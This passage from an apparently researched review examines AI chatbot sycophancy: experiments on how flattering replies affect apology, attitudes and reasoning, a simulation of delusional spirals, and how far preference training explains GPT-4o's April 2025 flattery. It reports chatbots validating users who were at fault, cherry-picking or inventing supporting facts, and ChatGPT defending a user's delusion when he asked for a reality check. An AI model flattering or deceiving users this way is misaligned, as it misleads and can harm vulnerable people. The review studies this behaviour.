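The percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model endorsed or objected in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice. Because the researchers chose Reddit posts on which the human verdict always went against the poster, any endorsement of those posters counted as a gap from the human verdict.

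The researchers then ran three experiments on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the human verdict that they were at fault, then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the last experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table gives the average difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups, on scales from 1 to 7.

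| Experiment | People | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly affected these ratings. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, which is closer to behaviour than giving a rating. In the non-sycophantic group, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

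It is less clear how much of the difference came from flattery. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the participant had done, so criticism might have made that group more apologetic while endorsement had little effect on the other. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

A later experiment with 1,099 people did include a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective, than people who had used the neutral one. Blaming someone else is a different measure from feeling right, so both papers' results can be true. But the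 new result suggests that some of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the disapproving replies. Cheng and Lee worked on both papers, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the difference.

Whether a weaker wish to apologise is a harm depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, strangers had judged the participant to be at fault. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other person's side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also didn't check whether any of the relationships later suffered.

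Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. They were also 13% more willing to use it again, both in the live chats and in the experiment that varied tone. These results fit preference data showing that people often favour agreement. Some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", although it had only taken their side.

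### Opinions, puzzles and money

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbots were also more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

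Of the two parts of sycophancy, the one-sided choice of facts shifted people's attitudes, and validation made them enjoy the conversation. A developer who removed only the validation might therefore leave the effect on attitudes intact.

The researchers had set up these chatbots to agree or disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show that a sufficiently one-sided chatbot can change opinions, but they are weaker evidence about the chatbots people ordinarily use.

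Ordinary chatbots seemed to mislead people in a reasoning test described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. In Wason's version, they learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12, which also fits. Each success makes them more confident, but the rule is simply that the numbers increase, and they can discover this only by trying a sequence that their guess rules out. Among 557 participants, talking to an unmodified chatbot raised confidence without bringing people closer to the right rule. The chatbot's sycophancy consisted of helping people find evidence that fit their guess, rather than evidence that could disprove it.

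*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems and found that a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. The sycophantic chatbot did harm mostly by failing to correct wrong beliefs.

#### An experiment that found the opposite

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant read about a task and said which way they were leaning. The researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with the same model instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants then made their final decision.

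The main measure was polarisation, the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions:

$$\text{polarisation} = \text{average choice}_{\text{leaned up}} - \text{average choice}_{\text{leaned down}}$$

Suppose people who lean towards generosity give a stranger $5 on average, and people who lean the other way give $1. Polarisation is the difference, $4. If a chatbot encourages both groups to do what they already meant to do, they might give $6 and $0.50 instead, which would raise polarisation to $5.50.

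The ordinary model was sycophantic. It offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% had expected an increase. Polarisation probably fell because even a flattering reply contained some useful information or an argument that the participant had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary model were more accurate.

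The more sycophantic version weakened this benefit, though it did not polarise choices compared with no chat. The experiment gives some support to Claim 4, which compares a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, because adding sycophancy pushed decisions back towards people's first inclinations. But it counts against the stronger idea that talking to a sycophantic chatbot is worse than deciding alone. It may be weak evidence about personal crises, where the user often knows more of the facts than the chatbot, which then has less to add.

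Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version of a model less useful and less enjoyable, whereas people in the other experiments preferred sycophancy. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on a personal problem, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly saying that it understood them best. The results may differ because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic model with an even more sycophantic one, and people may like some flattery without wanting more. Bad advice could also cost their participants money.

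### Weeks of use

In a four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). OpenAI's account, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists four outcomes: loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

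Both the mode and the type of conversation influenced dependence and problematic use, according to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). People who already trusted the chatbot or felt socially attracted to it became more dependent. Heavier users were also lonelier, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

This trial did not vary sycophancy, though it often appears in discussions of the subject. All nine groups used GPT-4o, so a flattering model could have affected them all equally without producing any difference between them. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a one-week experiment with a control group, people who talked to a companion chatbot were significantly less lonely afterwards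 than the controls on four of the seven days. That experiment didn't vary sycophancy either.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest trial that varied sycophancy. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. For the neutral one, a model removed validating language from each reply before the participant saw it. Participants with a chatbot held 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns, on subjects where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

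Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were closer to being as inclined to ask AI for advice as to ask a friend or relative. The gap between the two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, which puts the average person in one group at about the 58th percentile of the other.

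Most of the other results showed no effect. The sycophantic group was no less humble about its opinions than the neutral group, spent as much time with other people, and felt just as understood by them. Participants did not rate themselves higher relative to the average person, contrary to what Rathje and colleagues had found after brief conversations. Emotional well-being did not differ between the groups. Of the four primary outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only the preference for AI advice changed.

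These null results deserve as much weight as the positive ones. If sycophancy commonly made people unhappy or withdrawn within three weeks, it should probably have shown up in a trial of this size, on subjects chosen to bring out the damage. But an average can hide a few people who were badly affected. The drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that nearly everyone was slightly less satisfied, or that 5% of people fell by almost 4 points and nobody else changed. The researchers found that the main effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, but they did not select or compare people by psychiatric history.

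### A model of delusional spirals

Trying to induce a delusion in someone would be unethical, so researchers have used mathematical models instead. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she starts with a probability for a claim and revises it by exactly the right amount with each new piece of evidence.

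The simulated user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe. In each round, she says either that they are safe or that they are not, with a probability equal to her current confidence in that opinion. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth (vaccines are safe) and a 40% chance of supporting the false claim. With probability $s$, it responds sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just given and making it up if necessary. Otherwise, it responds impartially, reporting one of the two facts at random.

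The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each message multiplies her odds by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ in favour of the claim that the message supports. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if she becomes 99% sure of the false claim, or odds of 99 to 1, within 100 rounds. Since $1.5^{11} \approx 86$ and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$, she must receive 12 more messages for the false claim than against it. With an impartial chatbot, she has less than a 1% chance of ever becoming that sure.

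Write $q$ for her current confidence in the false claim. The probability that the next message supports it is

$$s\,q + (1-s) \times 0.4$$

| Confidence in the false claim | Impartial ($s=0$) | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 80% |

Evidence from an impartial chatbot tends to move the user towards the truth whatever she believes, whereas evidence from a sycophantic one tends to support what she already believes. At $s=0.8$, once she is about 53% confident in the false claim, the next message is more likely than not to support it. A few early messages that happen to favour the false claim can therefore lead her to end up believing it. The same mechanism helps a user who initially leans towards the truth reach it faster. In the simulations, spirals became more frequent as $s$ increased, and at $s=1$ half of the users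 ended up believing the false claim.

Chandra and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that made things up at random. The random chatbot caused fewer spirals at every level, because its made-up claims did not depend on the user's opinion.

#### Two remedies

The team next barred the chatbot from saying anything false, but it could still choose which of the two true facts to mention. When the user states the false claim, at least one fact supports it $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time. When she states the truth, the false claim gets support only if both facts favour it, which happens $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the time. If the chatbot always picks a fact that agrees with her when there is one, the evidence starts to favour the false claim once she is about 71% convinced of it. Spirals were rarer than with invented evidence but still occurred. Rathje and colleagues identified the same mechanism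 in political conversations, where a one-sided choice of facts moved people's attitudes.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This informed user tried to estimate how often it was, while also judging whether the claim was true. She did much better, but spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when $s$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to ignore it. A chatbot that flattered only with true facts was harder for her to detect.

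People can recognise flattery when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. But participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. People arguing about politics or their marriage may not be watching for flattery.

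#### What the model assumes

The simulated user learns about the claim only from the chatbot and can't consult friends, a doctor or a search engine. The claim is either true or false, and she knows exactly how informative each fact would be. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than estimating them from conversations. The simulations therefore show that sycophancy can produce spirals even when the user's reasoning is sound, but not how often it does.

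The starting point of 50% matters a great deal. Few people would think there was a 50% chance that they had overturned mathematics. If the user began at 1%, she would need 23 more messages for the false claim than against it. At $s=0.8$, only about 9% of the early messages would support it, since she would nearly always state the truth and the chatbot would agree with her. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer without changing the pattern. For an outlandish belief, though, something else, such as a manic episode or a chatbot that suggests the idea, has to bring the person to the point where the spiral can take over.

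The model also differs from the transcripts in the lawsuits in how the chatbot responds to doubt. A simulated user who voices doubt gets evidence that supports it. When Allan Brooks asked for a reality check, ChatGPT instead defended the belief that the conversation had built up. A model of that behaviour would probably produce more spirals, because users could no longer escape them by expressing doubt.

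*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) instead fits a statistical model to real conversations from the 19 people whose logs the previous section described. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A version of the model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted far better than one in which users influence chatbots but not the reverse. This supports what Dohnány and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification, a loop in which a chatbot's habits and a person's biases reinforce each other. However, no one assigned the chatbots' replies at random, so an earlier message from a chatbot might help to predict a user's later one because both reflect a worsening illness.

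### From questionnaire scores to psychosis

The trials and the lawsuits differ most obviously in how long people talked to the chatbot.

| Source | Exposure per person |
|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | A study with a median length of 5.4 minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One conversation of eight turns |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns |
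| Fang and colleagues | At least 2 hours 20 minutes over four weeks |
| Logs of 19 people in delusional spirals | About 20,000 messages on average |
| Allan Brooks | About 300 hours over three weeks |

The logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain 4,761 conversations with a median of only 14 messages, so a single conversation in a trial is not unusually short. But the trials do not include the hundreds of further conversations found in the logs, or the occasional very long one. Ibrahim and colleagues also reset the chat history after every conversation, whereas ChatGPT can retain a grand theory from one day to the next.

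The trials also vary a narrower range of behaviour, mainly how far a chatbot takes the user's side. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, points out that people use "sycophancy" for validating a belief, elaborating it, gushing about it and mirroring the user's emotions. In the delusion cases, ChatGPT also supplied new material, and this elaboration could have made the beliefs so absorbing.

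No published trial seems to have assigned people at risk of psychosis, mania or suicide to more and less sycophantic chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis. Six are conceptual, and one tests chatbots on invented cases. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports a similar test, in which researchers in New York and London played a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions more than Claude or a newer ChatGPT model did. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Such tests can find dangerous replies without endangering patients, but they can't measure how those replies affect patients.

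Trials in this group would be especially useful because illness may drive heavy chatbot use as well as result from it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, considers both directions equally plausible. Random assignment would separate the two effects.

A trial among healthy volunteers would have to be very large to find such harm. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% a week, about one of the 1,364 people in the three-week trial would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose that 0.07% is the rate with a less sycophantic chatbot and $p$ is the rate with a more sycophantic one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

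$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.0007 + p)}{(p - 0.0007)^2}$$

people. If sycophancy doubled the rate, that is about 34,000 people per group for one week. If it raised the rate by 10%, it is about 2.4 million. Following people for months would reduce these numbers, but a doubling would still be beyond most university trials. An increase of that size could easily exist without any of the published experiments detecting it.

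An ethics board would not let researchers assign patients with delusions to a chatbot designed to agree with them, but it might approve a trial that assigns them to a less sycophantic one. Many patients already use commercial chatbots, so researchers could leave half of the participants with their usual chatbot and offer the rest a version that validates their beliefs less, while clinicians follow both groups. Companies could run similar trials on many more people through their A/B tests, if they measured users' health as well as how users rate the responses.

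## How much the agreement between these sources adds

OpenAI, academic researchers, newspapers and plaintiffs' lawyers have all connected ChatGPT's flattery with people's approval of it, with harm to users, or with both. Several kinds of evidence are usually better than one, but how much better depends on whether they are about the same claim and whether a single mistake could have produced them all.

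Epidemiologists often face this problem, since they can't randomly assign people to drink or smoke for 30 years. They use a method called triangulation, named after the way surveyors calculate a distance they can't measure from distances they can.

### When agreement counts

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining approaches whose main biases differ and are probably unrelated. All the approaches must address the same causal question. Researchers should also consider when and for how long each approach measures exposure to the supposed cause, and state the likely biases of each. Ideally, some approaches would be biased in opposite directions.

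One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Breastfed children in mostly European studies have a lower body mass index, but better-off mothers in Britain breastfeed more often, so their children might be slimmer for other reasons. In a group of low- and middle-income countries, where better-off mothers were no more likely to breastfeed, researchers found no such difference. A trial in Belarus randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to a breastfeeding programme or to usual care. The programme greatly changed how mothers fed their babies but had no effect on the children's body mass index at about age six or eleven.

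The trial is convincing partly because its most likely bias would have favoured breastfeeding. Mothers in the programme might have taken up other healthy habits too, which would have made breastfeeding look more effective than it was.

Lawlor and colleagues added a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect. They chose pigeons getting into the family home. Breastfeeding was linked to fewer pigeons as strongly as to less obesity, so family circumstances probably explain both links.

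Methods that look different can still share a bias. A trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, might overestimate the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if statins also protect the heart in some other way. A study of people with genes that act on the same biological pathway could overestimate the effect for the same reason, so Lawlor and colleagues would not combine the two. They also don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because the same errors in the data affect every analysis.

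*Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) recommends finding the most important weakness in each study and then looking for evidence that doesn't share it. Munafò and Davey Smith proposed triangulation in 2018 as a protection against flawed ideas, according to *Path and Bayesian network analyses*.

Researchers should ideally plan all this in advance. *Causal inference with observational data* warns against picking sources afterwards because they support a conclusion. Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024), in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, advise researchers to write down what they expect each method to find. Nobody planned the research on sycophancy as a set, so anyone who combines it now already knows the results and could leave out the inconvenient ones.

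### Which evidence bears on which claim

In the table below, direct evidence concerns exactly what a claim describes, even if it is weak evidence. Indirect evidence makes a claim more plausible but needs a further assumption. "Silent" means the evidence would look much the same whether the claim was true or false.

| Evidence | Claim 1: approval favours agreement | Claim 2: training on approval raises sycophancy | Claim 3: this happened in the April 25 update | Claim 4: sycophancy harms some users |
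|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's posts and staff testimony | Indirect support | Indirect support | Direct support | Indirect support |
| The rollback | Silent | Silent | Indirect support | Silent |
| Preference datasets | Direct support, but weak in one dataset | Indirect support | Indirect support | Silent |
| Anthropic users' ratings | Indirect support | Indirect support | Indirect support | Indirect support |
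| Tests of reward models | Mixed | Mixed | Silent | Silent |
| Experiments that change the reward | Silent | Direct support | Indirect support | Silent |
| Comparisons of checkpoints | Indirect support | Mostly contrary | Silent | Silent |
| Lawsuits and case reports | Silent | Silent | Silent | Direct support, without a comparison group |
| Counts of users in crisis | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent without a baseline |
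| Randomised trials | Mostly direct support | Silent | Silent | Direct support for mild effects, contrary on well-being |

Claim 3 has direct support only from people at OpenAI. The lawsuits don't add to it, since they mostly concern other versions of GPT-4o. Much of the evidence that seems to agree therefore supports different claims. For example, a trial in which flattered people apologise less isn't evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused GPT-4o's flattery.

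Claim 1 comes closest to meeting the conditions for triangulation. Agreeable answers may also be warmer or better written, so preference data could exaggerate people's taste for agreement. But paid crowdworkers have little to gain from being told they are right, so their choices could understate how much real users like it. In randomised trials, participants don't choose which chatbot they use, so differences between the people who would choose each one can't explain why the flattering one is rated more highly. Participants preferred the more sycophantic version in most of the trials, though not in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

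For Claim 2, the two main kinds of evidence probably err in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who rewarded bad advice, which may exaggerate the effect of real approval. The checkpoint comparisons may understate this effect, because chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Williams and colleagues found dramatic changes in behaviour, while Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training plays only a secondary role. If both had found a large effect, their agreement would have been strong evidence.

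#### Differences in the amount of exposure

Sources can disagree about the size of an effect without any of them being wrong. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of blood pressure and heart disease. Genetic studies found the largest benefit from lower blood pressure, studies that followed people over time found a smaller one, and drug trials found the smallest. The known biases would have produced the opposite order. But the differences in blood pressure had lasted a lifetime in the genetic studies (about 55 years on average), about 13 years in the follow-up studies, and under 5 years in the trials. Once the researchers allowed for this, the results were broadly consistent.

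Differences in exposure might also explain some of the disagreement over Claim 2, since Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over repeated rounds, while the open models were trained on their preference data only once. However, the studies also used different models, prompts and judges, so nobody can yet plot their results on a single curve as the blood pressure researchers did with theirs.

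Exposure could explain why only the lawsuits describe severe harm, but it helps less with Claim 4 because the trials and the lawsuits also cover different outcomes. The trials make it more plausible that flattery can affect someone's judgement, but they add little evidence that it can cause or prolong psychosis.

### Who relied on whom

Triangulation also requires some independence between sources. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls sources independent if what one reports isn't affected by what the others report. Several of the sources on sycophancy aren't independent in this sense.

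OpenAI's postmortem cites no research papers, so it doesn't show directly which ones its writers had read. But it mentions that staff had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. It would be surprising if the staff didn't know the explanation that Sharma and colleagues had published in 2023. When OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreement, it may have been reporting something from its own data or applying the standard explanation to a new case.

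The postmortem then became evidence for the explanation. Shapira and colleagues describe the idea that optimising for people's preferences amplifies agreement, and write that public accounts from companies "are consistent with this narrative", citing OpenAI. That description is fair, but if OpenAI's staff learned the idea from the research, counting both the research and the postmortem counts part of the same evidence twice. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics doesn't depend on what happened at OpenAI, and they also ran their own tests on public reward models. They describe the earlier evidence on amplification as mostly observational.

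Yang and colleagues found that papers most often name preference training as the source of sycophancy. The researchers describe this as "a point widely repeated without explicit additional testing". Of the many papers that mention the explanation, only a few may therefore have tested it.

The lawsuits draw on OpenAI's account too. Michael Lines's complaint, for example, quotes the company's admission about the April update. Yang and colleagues mention such lawsuits when they describe the harms linked to sycophancy. Their experiments don't use the lawsuits, but a reader could easily mistake the citation for one of their findings.

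Some studies share data. Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, as did Bhattacharjee and colleagues, so both sets of results for that dataset come from the same people's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures for Chatbot Arena are more independent. The two studies of delusional conversations use the same 19 people's logs.

Many studies also use AI models as judges. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label answers, and Yang and colleagues used several OpenAI models. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, cautions that misclassified outcomes can bias different methods in the same direction. If AI judges tend to mistake kindness for sycophancy, as *FIGS* argues about ELEPHANT's scoring, they would exaggerate people's preference for sycophantic answers and the jump in social sycophancy after SFT, when models learn an assistant's warm manner. The same error could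 therefore inflate both the support for Claim 1 and the evidence against Claim 2.

Wolters also recommends involving different investigators, because researchers may look for results that confirm what they expect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Cheng all worked on the three-week trial. Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the warmth experiments, and Cheng also worked on the *Science* experiments. They still reported many null results, so their expectations are less likely to have determined what they found.

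Sharma and colleagues published in 2023 and Williams and colleagues in 2024, so OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update can't have influenced either paper. Williams and colleagues warned about training on user feedback before OpenAI described adding a training signal based on it. Their warning is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the event afterward, though the April flattery could still have had another cause.

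### What dependence does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much this dependence matters. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each finding $E$ multiplies the odds by a factor that compares how likely the finding would be in the two cases:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid \text{true})}{P(E_1 \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{true})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{false})} \times \cdots$$

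The second factor measures how much the second source adds once the first finding is known. It is smaller if the second source would probably have repeated any mistake in the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim starts at even odds and that each of three findings is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the findings are independent, they raise the odds to $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ to 1.

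Now suppose the second and third sources were written by people who had read the first. Suppose also that the second source reports the claim 90% of the time if it is true, and 60% of the time if it is false and the first source reported it by mistake. The second finding then multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. If the third does the same, the odds are $4 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 9$ to 1.

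| How the second and third findings relate to the first | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of it | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Partly dependent on it | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Mere repetitions of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The partly dependent findings still add evidence, but the chance that the claim is false is about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 65 if all three were independent.

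#### When repetition helps

According to what philosophers call the "variety-of-evidence thesis", independent lines of investigation confirm a claim better than repetitions of similar studies, other things being equal. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, note that the thesis sometimes fails. For example, a thermometer that gave random readings would be unlikely to show 39°C three times in a row, so three identical readings are evidence that it works. But a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high would also give three identical readings, so a second thermometer would help much more than a fourth reading in detecting that error.

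*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion. The thesis holds up better when unreliable sources are systematically biased than when they are random, although more independence doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. Research on sycophancy is more at risk from systematic bias than from random error. If people blame approval ratings whenever a chatbot flatters someone, ten more articles that do the same won't show if that explanation is wrong.

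#### Findings about different claims

The odds reach 64 to 1, or about 98%, only if all three findings support the same claim. If each supports a different claim, the odds of each claim rise from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. An account that combines the three claims is true only if all of them are, and if the claims are otherwise unrelated, the probability of that is $0.8^3$, or about 51%.

The common summary of events needs all four claims. If Claim 1 is 90% likely, and each later claim is 90% likely given that the ones before it are true, the whole story has a probability of

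$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$$

At least one part would be wrong about a third of the time. If Claim 3 were only 60% likely given Claims 1 and 2, the probability that every part is right would drop to 0.44.

This discount applies only to the whole story. Someone who wants to know whether sycophancy harms users needs to consider only Claim 4. Some versions of the story also depend on a fifth claim, that the April update harmed the people in the lawsuits, but the dates rule this out for at least two of them.

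### Rival explanations

Other explanations compete with different parts of the story, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | Evidence it fits well | Evidence it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or SFT | Open models were already sycophantic after SFT | Simulated approval taught a chatbot to treat two groups of users differently |
| Selection by A/B test | OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts | The sudden change in April |
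| System prompt | OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the prompt | OpenAI ruled out the "vibe" line |
| Memory | User profiles made models agree more | ChatGPT also praised joke business ideas |
| Long conversations | Gemini and Claude also supported Allan Brooks's theory late in the conversation | ChatGPT flattered users in single replies |
| Illness that came first | Lines's mania began before his worst conversations | Brooks gave up his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it |
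| Selective reporting | Lawyers and reporters look for bad outcomes | Researchers published null and contrary results |

#### Causes inside the model and the product

Pretraining and SFT explain a good deal of the sycophancy in open models, and SFT might also explain why GPT-4o became worse in April, long after OpenAI had first trained it. According to the postmortem, each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which OpenAI describes as starting with SFT on answers "written by humans or existing models". The "fresher data" in the April update might therefore have included new example answers. If those answers were warmer than the old ones, they could have made the model more sycophantic even without users' ratings. OpenAI didn't describe the data in enough detail to tell whether this happened.

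Choosing models by A/B test could make them much more sycophantic over time. Suppose OpenAI releases the most popular of five finalists each time, and popularity has a correlation of 0.5 with sycophancy. If both follow a bell curve, the most popular finalist is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for popularity, and so about $0.5 \times 1.16 = 0.58$ standard deviations above the mean for sycophancy. If each new set of finalists starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, five rounds would raise sycophancy by about 2.9 standard deviations.

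This illustrative calculation fits gradual change better than the jump in April. A single round of selection would usually produce only a modest increase in sycophancy, unless one finalist was far more sycophantic than the others, and selection would not explain how training made that finalist so sycophantic. Selection also relies on users' approval, so it is an alternative explanation to the thumbs signal but is consistent with the broader idea that pursuing approval makes chatbots flatter people.

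The system prompt seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the April change, since OpenAI ruled out the most suspicious line. Memory could have contributed, though praising a plan to sell "shit on a stick" doesn't seem to require any knowledge of the person asking. If memory was important, users who had switched it off or just opened an account should have seen much less flattery from the same version. OpenAI could check this in its records.

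#### Causes in the conversation and the user

The length of the conversations could explain the severe cases, regardless of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. But both length and training could also contribute, because users may talk longer with a chatbot that flatters them and so reach the point where its safeguards are less reliable.

Earlier illness is the most serious alternative to Claim 4 in cases like Lines's. If illness alone explained the crises, they would have been about as common with a less sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 offered a chance to test this, but people might have written differently to the new model. A negative control, like the pigeons in the breastfeeding study, would help. OpenAI could compare the change in how often users showed signs of mania with the change in how often they mentioned something that flattery shouldn't affect, such as a migraine.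 If both fell by the same proportion, the change probably reflected how people wrote or how well the classifier worked. If only the signs of mania fell, the case for an effect on users would be stronger, though people might still have become less willing to share grand ideas with GPT-5.

#### Selective reporting

Selective reporting can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose that a study supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One such result, from the only study anyone ran, multiplies the odds by 4. Now suppose that four teams run the study and publish only supportive results, and a reader learns only that at least one team found support. The factor becomes

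$$\frac{1 - 0.2^4}{1 - 0.8^4} = \frac{0.998}{0.590} \approx 1.7$$

Researchers did share expectations about sycophancy. Most of those Conlon and Schwardmann asked predicted the opposite of what the experiment found. But Conlon and Schwardmann published that result, and Yang and colleagues published one that went against the usual explanation, so the research literature doesn't consist only of confirmations. Selection is a much bigger problem for the lawsuits and news stories.

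### The case for preference training

The experiments that changed the reward are the best evidence for the preference-training explanation. In one, feedback from simulated users taught a chatbot to give worse advice to people whose favourite colour was red, which pretraining and SFT can't explain. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 20 pairs of training runs, the model whose judge favoured the more agreeable value always ended up more sycophantic. If the judges' instructions had made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in a million tries. The values they picked at random, which served as a kind of negative control, produced no such pattern.

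Because preference training rewards approval, it also gives a reason to expect a model that both flatters people and does well in A/B tests. The other explanations cover the facts about GPT-4o separately, since SFT could account for the flattery and selection could account for the release.

The checkpoint comparisons are weak evidence against this, because most of the preferences in those studies came from other language models. Even if AI judges' preferences had little effect on a small model, ratings from millions of real users could still have had a larger effect on GPT-4o.

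### The case against preference training

The explanation most needs a comparison of models trained with and without real users' ratings, and that is still missing. The closest experiments don't show that ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour agreement strongly enough to matter, and some results suggest that they don't. Anthropic's reward model was roughly neutral towards disempowering answers. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction over agreement on most prompts.

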